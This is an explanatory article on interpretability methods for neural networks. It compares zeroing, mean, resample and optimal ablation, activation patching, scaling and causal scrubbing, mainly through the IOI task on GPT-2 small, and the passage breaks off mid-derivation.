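# Discrete and continuous interventions on the components of neural networks: zeroing, corrupting and scaling

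## What it means to intervene on part of a model

To intervene on part of a trained neural network, a researcher changes that part's output while the model processes an input and measures how the model's answer changes. The intervention changes only the values computed during that run, not the model's weights. Interventions are a main tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out, part by part, the procedures a network carries out.

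Researchers turned to intervention because observation had proved unreliable. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces this shift to studies from 2019. One found that a model could reach identical predictions with very different attention patterns (the weights that show which words a model draws on). Another found that deleting the most heavily weighted words often had little effect. If a pattern can change while the answer stays the same, the pattern alone does not explain the answer. Altering a part and measuring how the answer changes gives better evidence, but the conclusion it supports depends on what the experimenter put in the part's place and how far the part's output moved.

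### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, each vector has 1,600 entries. At first the vector encodes only the token and its position. Each layer then adds to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The usual description of the residual stream follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021).

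Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: at each position it computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, takes a weighted mix of what it reads there, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the stream. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It consists of many neurons, each of which computes a single number from the stream and adds its own fixed output vector in proportion to that number. If x is the stream as it enters a layer, and one leaves out the normalisation steps, the layer does this:

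x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs, computed from x)

x_next = x_mid + (MLP output, computed from x_mid)

GPT-2 small, the model in many of these experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in total. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

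The final vector is therefore a sum of one term per component. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, call this additive structure critical for the analysis because it lets a researcher split a prediction into the contributions of separate components. The model is still non-linear, because each component computes a non-linear function of what it reads from the stream. A change to one head's output therefore affects the logits directly, and also indirectly through every later component that reads the altered stream.

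### The IOI task and the logit difference

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a small grammatical task that shows what these experiments measure. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to". The correct continuation is "Anne", the person receiving the book. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They picked the task because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

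"Interpretability in the Wild" traced most of GPT-2 small's ability to predict the right name to 26 attention heads. Three of these, the Name Mover Heads, place most of their attention on the right name (0.59 on average) and copy it towards the output. Two others, the Negative Name Mover Heads, lower the right name's score.

Their main measure is the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one:

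logit difference = logit(Anne) − logit(Tom)

Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Since softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 3.56 makes Anne about 35 times as probable as Tom (e^3.56 ≈ 35). But the right name had an average probability of only 49%, with most of the rest going to words that are neither name. The same model's accuracy can therefore differ considerably between scoring rules. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports roughly 80% accuracy for GPT-2 small on IOI, which would be unsurprising if a correct answer there has to score above every other word in the vocabulary, not just the other name.

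The logit difference suits a residual stream because both are sums of contributions from the model's components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. It adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components do, but its effect on the probability of the right answer depends on the starting point. They estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Accuracy is even less suitable because it changes only when one answer overtakes another. As a component is gradually scaled down, accuracy may stay the same and then jump, even if the change inside the model is smooth.

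A logit difference can rise because the right name's logit rose or because the wrong name's fell. An intervention that only damages the model can also look helpful if the model favoured the wrong name to begin with. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits as well.

### Clean and corrupted runs

Many interventions need a second input to compare with or copy from. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard experiment as three passes through the model.

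1. In the clean run the model processes the original sentence, and the researcher stores the activations, that is, the outputs of the components under study.
2. In the corrupted run it processes an altered sentence. For IOI they replace the second mention of the giver with the other name, which yields "When Anne met with Tom, Anne gave the book to". The right answer is now Tom.
3. In the patched run the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored one from the clean run.

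They report how much of the gap the patch closes:

recovered share = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference between Anne and Tom is +3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and +0.7 after the patch. The recovered share is then 4.2 / 7 = 0.6. A value of 1 would mean patching this one component fully restored the original behaviour.

Researchers can also copy in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to find what breaks the behaviour. Statisticians had the underlying idea first and called it causal mediation analysis. *PatchLens* (2026), an explanation for non-experts, describes the technique as setting an intermediate variable to the value it would have had under a different input.

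The choice of corruption determines what the experiment can detect. Swapping which name occurs twice, as above, reveals components that carry the recipient's identity. It does not reveal components whose output is the same for both sentences, such as one that only signals that a name should come next. Wang and colleagues instead used sentences with three unrelated names to remove the repetition, which the model uses as a clue.

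### One formula for most interventions

Once a researcher has picked a component, two choices remain: what value to move its activation towards, and how far. Most of the methods in the literature fit one formula:

h' = r + s(h − r)

An intervention on an activation can be written as h' = r + s(h − r), where h is the original activation, r is the replacement value, h' is the activation the model goes on to use, and s is the fraction of the difference between h and r that the researcher keeps. When s = 1, the activation is unchanged, and when s = 0, r fully replaces it. Values between 0 and 1 give a partial intervention, with h' on the straight line between r and h. Values above 1 move the activation further from r, which amplifies whatever distinguishes it from r. Negative values move it to the opposite side of r, and s = −1 gives the mirror image of h about r. The intervention strength is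 1 − s, the distance moved towards r as a share of the full distance from h to r.

A made-up head with a two-dimensional output illustrates the choices. The first number is how strongly the head favours Anne over Tom, and the second is how strongly it signals that some name comes next, which raises both names equally. The head outputs h = (4, 2) on the clean sentence and (−4, 2) on the partner sentence, where Tom is the right answer. Its average over many IOI sentences is (0, 2), since neither name is favoured overall but a name always comes next. On one randomly drawn sentence, it outputs (−1, 3).

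| Intervention | r | s | h' for h = (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any | 1 | (4, 2) |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Mean ablation | average, (0, 2) | 0 | (0, 2) |
| Half-strength mean ablation | average, (0, 2) | 0.5 | (2, 2) |
| Resample ablation | random input's activation, (−1, 3) | 0 | (−1, 3) |
| Counterfactual patching | partner's activation, (−4, 2) | 0 | (−4, 2) |
| Scaling down | (0, 0) | 0.5 | (2, 1) |
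| Scaling up | (0, 0) | 2 | (8, 4) |
| Scaling with reversal | (0, 0) | −1 | (−4, −2) |
| Added noise (0.7, −1.1) | none | none | (4.7, 0.9) |

Scaling is the special case r = 0, where the formula reduces to h' = s·h and s is the scaling factor. Zero ablation is scaling with s = 0. If s is restricted to values between 0 and 1, it is a gate.

Zero and mean ablation both remove the push towards Anne, so they have the same direct effect on the logit difference. But zero ablation also deletes the signal that a name is due, which affects later components that use it. Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation partly because it removes the information that varies across the reference sentences and preserves what is constant. Scaling has the same side effect as zeroing. Halving the vector about zero gives (2, 1), which also halves the signal that a name is due, whereas going halfway to the mean gives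 (2, 2), which leaves that signal unchanged.

The vector (−4, 2) can also arise in two ways. Counterfactual patching produces it by setting r to the partner's activation and s to 0. Setting r to the mean and s to −1 gives the same vector, because in this example the mean lies exactly midway between the two sentences' activations. So "full replacement" and "reversal" can describe the same altered activation, and a value of s is meaningful only when r is also known.

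The sign of s also doesn't determine whether an intervention pushes the output towards or away from an answer. For a Name Mover Head, s = 2 raises the score of the right name. For a Negative Name Mover Head, s = 2 lowers it, and removing the head helps. When Wang and colleagues replaced the direct contribution of either of the two Negative Name Mover Heads with its value on a sentence with unrelated names, the logit difference went up.

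### Why added noise does not fit

The last row has no r or s because noise corruption adds a random vector to the original activation, h' = h + e, and e is not chosen to move h towards a particular replacement value. In the example, (4.7, 0.9) lies on none of the lines that join h to zero, the mean, the random input or the partner. In two dimensions, the result would land on one of those lines only if the random vector pointed exactly along it, and with hundreds or thousands of dimensions even a rough match is improbable. Any alteration fits the formula if its result is called the replacement value and s is set to 0, so fitting h + e in this way would be uninformative.

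A single neuron is an exception because its activation is one number. All its possible values lie on one line, so noise amounts to choosing s at random, as long as h and r differ.

The experimenter controls the strength of the noise by setting its spread. Widening the spread moves the activation further from where it was, though in no consistent direction. Experimenters usually add the noise somewhere other than the component under study. Zhang and Nanda add it to the embeddings of the key words, which are the vectors with which the residual stream starts. They use normally distributed noise with a spread of three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. This produces the corrupted run, in which they then restore single components from the clean run. The second step is ordinary patching and fits the formula, with the clean activation as r.

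Adding a steering vector to an activation moves the activation off the line for the same reason that adding noise does, but researchers choose the vector's direction to change the output in a particular way.

### What "continuous" can mean

The usual way to isolate the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour is to zero or corrupt everything else. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du et al., 2024) contrasts this with its own method, which multiplies activations by learned numbers. The paper calls the usual way discrete because it "cannot smoothly facilitate different intervention strengths and directions", and calls scaling continuous because it can. These may be two different kinds of intervention, or the discrete kind may only be a single point in a continuous range.

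Algebraically, discrete and continuous interventions are cases of one formula, h' = r + s(h − r), where h is the original activation, r is a replacement value and s sets how much of the original remains. The scaling operator h' = h(1 + βα), with α a learned number for each component and β a strength set by the user, is the case where r = 0 and s = 1 + βα. When βα = −1, this is zero ablation. Mean ablation and patching use s = 0, and they also become adjustable if s can take other values. The survey by Zhang and colleagues nevertheless lists ablation and patching as one way to alter an activation and scaling as another, and reserves the word "continuous" for scaling. Yet the same survey describes integrated gradients, which scores components by averaging gradients along a path from a baseline value to the actual activation, and that path is the general formula with s running from 0 to 1.

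Part of the disagreement comes from the word "continuous", which covers at least three properties.

An operator is **adjustable** if it accepts any strength. Every row of the table except noise meets this definition once the researcher can vary s, and noise has a similar setting in its spread. For instance, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) write the swap between an activation and its partner's with a fraction that can take any value, including values past the partner. If "continuous" means only this, the contrast that Stoehr and colleagues draw is a matter of habit, because people usually run ablations at s = 0 but could choose other values.

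An optimiser can learn the strength s by gradient descent, adjusting it for many components at once until some objective stops improving. This requires a continuously adjustable operator, because there is no gradient to follow between two isolated settings. A researcher can also vary such an operator by hand, for example by trying ten values of s. Unlike a hand-set strength, a learned one depends on the objective being optimised. A continuous search can still produce a discrete result, as when an optimiser moves gates through intermediate values and leaves them at 0 or 1.

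On a **calibrated** scale, one unit of strength stands for the same meaningful amount in every component and on every input. Adjustable and learned scales are not automatically calibrated. For example, if a neuron outputs 4 on the clean sentence and −4 on its partner, setting it to zero moves it by half the difference between the two. If another neuron outputs 104 and 96, the difference is again 8, but setting it to zero moves it by 13 times that difference. Both experiments are called zero ablation, with s = 0, but the second intervention is 26 times as large by this measure. Ahmad and colleagues therefore measure strength in units of the pair's own difference, which they call the dose.

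Stoehr and colleagues use a scale that is adjustable, learned and arguably, in part, calibrated. Their training objective ties β = 1 to the right answer and β = −1 to the wrong one, so the unit is defined by the model's output. Ahmad and colleagues define their dose by the activations that the two sentences naturally produce, which involves no learning.

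## The case for removing a component: zero, mean and optimal constants

Many researchers who ablate a component want to know how much the model depends on it. The most direct test is to remove the component completely and measure how much worse the model does. Weakening it by 30% would instead show how sensitive the output is to the size of the component's contribution.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give this view its most exact form. They measure a component's importance by the ablation loss gap:

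gap = loss with the component ablated − loss of the intact model

The loss is the average distance between a model's predictions on a task and the intact model's predictions, measured for instance by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. The intact model's loss is then zero, so the gap in loss after ablation is how far the ablation moves the predictions on average. Li and Janson prefer this to measures based on gradients, which describe the effect of a very small change. In a highly non-linear model, the gradient at the component's normal output may poorly predict the effect of removing the component.

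Researchers who take this view all set s to 0 in the formula h' = r + s(h − r), but they disagree about r, the value that replaces the component's output.

### The case for zero

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so setting that output to zero is the same as deleting the component from the network. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, point out that zeroing is therefore a form of pruning, and that a head's parameters can be removed if zeroing it does no harm. Zeroing also needs no reference data or partner sentences and works on any task. Two groups that zero the same head in the same model run the same experiment, whereas their experiments would differ if each group computed its own average.

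These advantages matter most on open-ended tasks. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, study how training a model to reason in long written steps changes its attention heads. They compare circuits (subsets of components that account for a behaviour) before and after training, and call the heads that appear only afterwards reasoning heads. They zero groups of roughly 5 to 10 heads and rerun the benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, solves in one attempt. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

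| Heads zeroed | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| Heads found only in the original model's circuits | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| Heads from a general-knowledge quiz circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Park and colleagues defend zeroing because they want to test necessity, that is, how the benchmark score changes when a group of heads stops contributing altogether. Mean ablation would need a reference set that matches the test prompts in structure and token position. Such a set is easy to build for 15 sentence templates but hard to build for competition problems, where prompts differ in length and meaning and the model may be at any stage of its reasoning. In a pilot on AMC, they applied the same mean ablation to five reasoning heads and to five heads from the original model, and ablating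 either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. They concluded that mean ablation, at least with the reference set they could build, barely distinguished between the groups.

The pilot does not establish that using the mean was the problem. Removing either group may cause the same drop because the two groups matter equally, and an operator that separates them is better only if they differ. In the main results, zeroing did separate the two kinds of head on AMC, but by six points and in favour of the original model's heads. Some of the other differences are also small. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to about one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, zeroing any of the three groups raised the AIME'24 score from 40.0 to between 50.0 and 53.3, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the test isolates each group's function.

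Park and colleagues treat a large drop after zeroing as evidence only of necessity under complete removal, and they accept that mean ablation is often preferable in controlled settings such as IOI.

### The case for the mean

Park and colleagues also give the clearest account of what separates the two operators. A head's output on an input x is the sum of two parts:

output(x) = average output + deviation(x)

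Zeroing a component removes both its average output and the deviation from that average, which depends on the input, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Removing the average can itself do damage, because later layers were trained with that constant present. In the IOI example, the signal that a name is due is such a constant. Zero has no special status for those layers, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call it an arbitrary value, although they use zeroing in their own main experiments.

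García-Carrasco and colleagues found a large practical difference between zero and mean ablation when they pruned GPT-2 small. They ablated one component at a time, working backwards from the last layer, and measured how much further each ablation moved the predictions from the original model's. If the increase was below a threshold, they permanently removed the component. Zeroing leaves nothing behind after removal, but mean ablation leaves a bias, a fixed vector that the model keeps adding to the residual stream.

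The test task was to predict the last letter of a three-letter acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (" followed by "CEO". Zeroing could shrink the model by at most about 20% before accuracy collapsed towards zero, and repeated runs at the same threshold gave inconsistent results. Mean ablation produced a model 33% smaller that kept all of its MLP layers but only two of its 144 attention heads, and it scored 100% on the validation set. (Sizes exclude the embedding matrices.) When MLP layers could be pruned as well, a model 66% smaller scored 83.6%. Mean ablation also did well on IOI, where models about 72% smaller averaged 96.5%.

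Their explanation is that zeroing a component is more likely to push later components outside their usual range, which makes more of the network look essential than really is. The pruning result supports this. Neither the zeroed nor the mean-ablated model contains any information from the removed heads, so if zeroing hurts more, the extra harm must come from the missing constant.

The value used in mean ablation depends on which inputs the researcher averages over and whether each token position gets its own average. This value can also be abnormal for the component. If a neuron outputs 6 on half the inputs and 14 on the other half, mean ablation replaces its output with 10, which later components have never received from it.

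### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson begin by asking what an ablation should measure. Their motivating question is how well the model could have done on the task, at best, without the component.

"Performance on the task" means closeness to the intact model's predictions. "The model could have" means that the experimenter may change only this component. "Without the component" means that the replacement value must carry no information about the current input. The argument depends mostly on the word "best". If two ablations both remove all of a component's information about the input but one hurts the model more, the additional harm must come from the replacement value, because both ablations lose the same information.

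They call the first kind of harm deletion. Later components lose the information about the input that the component's output carried. The second kind is spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later components false information. In the IOI task, a name-moving head might receive an activation that normally means "the answer is Tom", and the model would then process the sentence as if it were a different one. Or the activation might point to a name that appears nowhere in the sentence, contradicting the other heads' outputs. Training never included that combination, so the model's later activations may become incoherent.

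On this view, only deletion reflects the component's importance. Zeroing a head that carries nothing useful for the task could still produce a large gap if zero happens to resemble a strong signal for something else.

### The optimal constant

An ablation is total, in Li and Janson's terminology, if the replacement value, whether fixed or random, is statistically independent of the input. Zero and mean ablation are total, and so is resample ablation, since its random input is drawn independently of the current one. Counterfactual patching is partial, because the partner sentence shares most of its words with the original and its activation can contain information about some of them. Adding noise to an activation is also partial, since the original activation is still part of the sum.

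Among total ablations, they look for the one that does the least harm. Write g(a) for the average loss over the task's inputs when the component outputs the same constant a every time:

g(a) = average over inputs x of the distance between M(x, a) and M(x)

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction, and M(x, a) is the prediction when the component's output is a. The optimal constant a* is the value that minimizes g, and optimal ablation replaces the component's output with a*.

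They prove in a few lines that no total ablation has a smaller gap:

1. Any total ablation draws its replacement value a from some distribution, without regard to the input.
2. For each value a that it might draw, the average loss over inputs is g(a). This step needs the independence, because otherwise certain values of a would tend to go with certain inputs.
3. The gap of the ablation as a whole is therefore the average of g(a) over the values it draws.
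4. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value that goes into it, and the smallest possible value of g is g(a*).

So gap(optimal) = g(a*) ≤ average of g(a) = gap(any total ablation).

In a simple invented example, a neuron outputs 6 on half the inputs and 14 on the other half. The loss is the squared error in what one later component computes from that output. In the first version, the later component passes the number on unchanged. In the second, it computes the number's distance from 10, which is always 4 in the intact model.

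| Replacement | Loss if the number itself matters | Loss if only the distance from 10 matters |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 116 | 36 |
| Mean (10) | 16 | 16 |
| Resample (6 or 14 at random) | 32 | 0 |
| Optimal constant | 16 (at 10) | 0 (at 6 or 14) |

In the first version, the mean is the optimal constant, and the loss of 16 comes entirely from removing the information about which of the two values was right. Resampling doubles the loss, because half the time it supplies the wrong value instead of the average. In the second version, that information was never needed, so the loss from deletion is zero. The mean still produces a loss of 16, all of it from spoofing, and zero does badly in both versions.

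There is no formula for a* in a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The resulting constant may fall short of the true optimum, which would make the gap they report slightly too large. They also acknowledge that even the true optimum may not remove all spoofing. If a component normally sends a strong and exact signal, every value it could output may convey specific information to later components, so no constant would represent "no information".

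Optimal ablation combines a discrete intervention with a continuous search. The optimiser adjusts the constant r gradually, in a continuous space with one dimension for each entry of the component's output, but s stays at 0 throughout, so none of the original activation gets through. Stoehr and colleagues instead hold r at 0 and learn scaling factors that set how much of the component to keep.

The constant used in optimal ablation must be learned separately for each task. It must also be learned for each set of ablated components, since the best constant for one head depends on what the others are doing. Some automated circuit searches test thousands of connections one after another, and they cannot use optimal ablation because each test would need a new round of training.

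### Results on IOI and beyond

Li and Janson compared the methods on IOI by ablating the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time. The table's middle column gives the optimal gap as a percentage of each method's gap, for the median component. The last column gives each method's rank correlation with counterfactual patching, which is 1 if both methods rank the components' importance in the same order.

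| Operator | Optimal gap as a share of this gap | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual inputs | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual patching | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, the zero gap is about nine times the optimal gap and the mean gap about three times. If the argument about spoofing is right, 89% of the zero gap and 67% of the mean gap come from the replacement value, not from the lost information.

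The correlations show that the operators rank the components differently, with zero ablation as the outlier, so the ratios reflect more than a change of units. Li and Janson use counterfactual patching as the yardstick because a partner sentence with most of the same words should cause few contradictions inside the model. It is not a ground truth, though, and they acknowledge that it is only a partial ablation. The correlation of 0.907 shows that optimal ablation yields nearly the same ranking as counterfactual patching without partner sentences, which are difficult or impossible to design for many tasks.

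Li and Janson found larger differences for circuits, where the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit at once. With 1,000 connections kept, the best IOI circuit under optimal ablation had a gap 32% lower than the best under counterfactual patching, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. They also tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. Under the other operators, an automated search found circuits with fewer connections and gaps 84–85% lower than the manual one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on the manual one by only 29%. Li and Janson count this in favour of their operator, since the manual circuit rests on a detailed understanding of the task. The evidence is suggestive but not independent, because Wang and colleagues relied on ablation experiments to find that circuit.

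A third application concerns factual recall in GPT-2 XL. To find where the model retrieves a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, researchers usually add noise to the embeddings of the sentence's subject and then restore one group of layers at a time. Li and Janson replaced the embeddings with an optimised constant instead. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% in the intact model to 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant, which would be expected if noise leaves part of the subject readable. The constant also showed more clearly which layers matter. Restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability, while the peak with noise was 20.2%. In windows centred on layers 15–23, which seem to contribute little, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

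The main objection to optimal ablation is that the search for the least harmful constant may find one that activates a route to the answer which the model does not normally use. The gap would then be small even though the model normally uses the ablated component. Li and Janson accept that this can happen, especially where several computational paths lead to the same conclusion. They reply that a model is unlikely to keep many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, since the redundancy would waste capacity. This argument is weaker for models that show self-repair, where later components partly make up for an ablated one, because these models evidently do have spare routes.

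Another way to avoid spoofing would be to train the model so that zero is neutral. Dropout sets random parts of the network to zero during training, so later components learn to treat zero as the absence of a signal. Li and Janson agree that zeroing would then measure deletion accurately. But a researcher who retrains a model is no longer studying the original. Dropout also encourages the model to spread each computation over many components, which makes it harder to say what any one of them does.

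### Where zero and mean disagree

The choice of constant can reverse a conclusion. In a small 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, the experimenter looked for the attention head behind a feature that responded to repeated words. The feature was a pattern of activity found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into more interpretable parts. Zeroing head 3 in layer 12 cut the feature's activation by 57%, which looked like a clear link between the two. But replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%, and no head in the layer moved it by more than about 14% under mean ablation.

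The feature may depend on the average of head 3's output, which zeroing removes and mean ablation keeps. This would explain both results: the head would support the feature without supplying information about whether a word has just been repeated. The experiment covered only one layer of one model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Zeroing and mean ablation gave similar results for a second feature, which fell by about 30% when either was applied to head 6.

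A broader check by Li and Subramani had the opposite outcome. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They zeroed each task's circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on every task, for 180 combinations of model, circuit and task. They then repeated the measurements with mean ablation, averaging over the corrupted inputs of the task being tested. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the accuracy drops from zeroing and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they selected the neurons.

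They also calculated a necessity score, which is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of a random set of components of the same size and type, divided by the model's normal accuracy. With their main selection method, circuits of heads and MLP layers averaged 0.56 under zeroing and 0.59 under mean ablation, while neuron circuits averaged 0.49 under both. The largest differences came with the second selection method, where the score for one Llama model's neuron circuits fell from 0.49 under zeroing to 0.36 under mean ablation.

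The two sets of results are compatible, since they come from very different measurements. Li and Subramani removed whole circuits, often tens of components including many of the MLP layers, and counted right and wrong answers. After so many removals, the choice of replacement value probably makes little difference. The Gemma experiment removed one head and tracked one feature on a fine scale, where a missing constant is easy to see. Li and Janson also found substantial differences when they compared single components on IOI. Either operator is likely adequate for testing whether a large circuit matters at all, but a researcher who wants to attribute a particular effect to a particular head should at least try both.

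Different operators can agree on a result that reveals little about a component's role. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own circuit did hardly more damage than ablating another task's circuit. With their main selection method, the difference averaged 0.7 percentage points under zeroing and 1.6 under mean ablation. The model needs these components for nearly everything. The quiz heads in Park and colleagues' small model may be a similar case, since zeroing them brought all four scores to zero.

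### What a fixed strength hides

Full removal yields one measurement per component. If removing a head lowers the logit difference by 1, halving the head's output might lower it by 0.5, leave it almost unchanged, or lower it by more than 1. A researcher who only removes heads cannot tell these cases apart or learn what would happen if a head's output grew.

Park and colleagues have data on this from Qwen3-8B, a model that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. They took heads that appeared only in the circuits for answering without reasoning, and either zeroed them or multiplied their output by 0.5. The scores are again percentages of problems solved on one attempt, and MATH is another set of mathematics problems.

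| Heads' output | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | AMC | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30.0 | 13.3 | 67.4 | 44.9 | 81.4 |
| Halved | 20.0 | 23.3 | 56.6 | 51.0 | 81.8 |
| Zeroed | 36.6 | 20.0 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 83.6 |

The halved row lies between the other two only on MATH, whereas it would do so on every benchmark if effects grew steadily with strength. On AIME'24, halving the heads hurt even though zeroing them helped. The AIME differences are only a few problems each, so much of this may be due to chance, but the table doesn't support the assumption that full removal is just a stronger version of partial removal.

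Defenders of removal can answer that partial strengths do not address their question, which is what the model can do without the component's information. If a head outputs (4, 2) and the experimenter halves it to (2, 1), doubling the result recovers the original, so no information about the input is lost. The same is true of scaling to 1%. By Li and Janson's definition, every such intervention is partial, and only s = 0 removes the information. Intermediate strengths can still help in finding what to remove. Li and Janson mix original and replacement values in varying proportions while they search for a circuit, but the circuit they report either keeps or removes each connection.

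This reply is right about information, but it accounts less well for how the network uses that information. Later components have fixed weights, so they cannot double a halved signal to recover it. A head at 1% strength still carries all of its information in principle, but it may have almost no influence on the answer. The reply also applies only to ranking components by importance. A researcher who wants to change the model's behaviour also needs to know what happens at other strengths, including those above 1 and below 0, and no choice of constant will show that.

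## The case for substituting activations from other inputs, or noise

A component may never output zero, its mean or an optimised constant on real inputs. Many researchers therefore replace its activation with one that it produced on a different input, so that the test compares two values that the model can compute.

Resample ablation takes the replacement activations from a random input, while counterfactual patching takes them from an input the researcher chose to differ from the original in one respect. Noise corruption adds random noise to a sentence's embeddings. This produces a corrupted run without the researcher having to find a second sentence, but the values are no longer realistic.

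### Why draw the replacement at random

The fullest argument for resampling comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Causal Scrubbing* takes the claim that a component doesn't matter for some behaviour to mean that the behaviour may depend on the general distribution of the component's activations, but not on which input produced which activation. The claim can't mean that later components ignore the output, because then an experimenter could replace that output with an enormous number and nothing would change. In practice, this would wreck the model.

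Resampling directly tests that claim. Over many draws, the component outputs the same values with the same frequencies as before, but the values have no connection to the current input.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* lists three problems with zero and mean ablation. One is that both can take the model outside its normal range.

The effect on measured performance can also be arbitrary. Suppose a model predicts a number, and setting an irrelevant module to its mean, a value it never takes in normal use, happens to raise the prediction. Mean ablation then increases the error on examples where the model already guesses too high, which makes the module look useful, and reduces the error where the model guesses too low, which makes the module look harmful.

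The remaining problem is that replacing an activation with a constant removes variation that the model may rely on. In their example, a model trained with dropout has three modules, M1, M2 and M3. It normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout disables M2, it switches to M3 and does almost as well. Zeroing M2 triggers the same switch, so M2 appears irrelevant. Resampling M2 does not trigger the switch, so the model keeps using M2's output, which is now wrong, and performs much worse.

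This example shows how Chan and colleagues differ from Li and Janson. Li and Janson ask how well the model could do without the component, and zeroing gives the right result here because the model could do almost as well. Chan and colleagues ask whether the model normally uses the information in the component's output, which it does in this example.

Li and Janson would attribute the extra damage from resampling to spoofing, because M2 now supplies false information about the input. A participant in the forum thread *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation* similarly objects that resampling biases the model towards one particular corrupt output. Averaging over many draws evens out the bias towards any single wrong answer, but the model still processes specific false information on each draw. A large drop after resampling is therefore good evidence that later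 components use the component's output, but poor evidence of how much the model would lose if that output were merely uninformative.

### Testing a whole explanation by resampling

Causal scrubbing extends resampling from testing one component to testing a complete hypothesis about how a model works. If the hypothesis is correct, certain swaps of activations should make no difference, and the experimenter performs as many of these swaps as possible at once.

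Suppose the inputs are triples of numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, component B does the same for the second, and component C is irrelevant. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activations on these two inputs should be interchangeable. B's should not be, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. C can take its activation from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and applies the same reasoning to whatever feeds into each component.

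Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The score is 100% if the swaps leave the loss unchanged and 0% if they raise it to what it would be with the correct labels shuffled. Two partial hypotheses scored 88% and 84%, and a more detailed hypothesis combining them scored 72%. The group also tested accounts of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by predicting B after A if AB occurred earlier. A simple account scored 35%, and a more elaborate one scored 86%.

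Passing the test doesn't prove a hypothesis. If two components' activations normally vary together and the experimenter resamples them separately, their sum varies less than usual. This can improve performance and make an incomplete explanation look better. Failing the test is more informative. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later wrote that its core contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the group to abandon such research within months. In his view, few others adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad.

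### How far a resampled activation moves

Resampling always sets s to 0 in h' = r + s(h − r), but r changes from draw to draw, so the distance the activation moves changes too. For the neuron that outputs 6 on half the inputs and 14 on the other half, mean ablation always moves the activation by 4, while resampling leaves it unchanged half the time and moves it by 8 the other half.

There is a general rule behind this. If h and r are independent draws from the same distribution, with mean m, then:

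average of |h − r|² = average of |h − m|² + average of |r − m|² = 2 × average of |h − m|²

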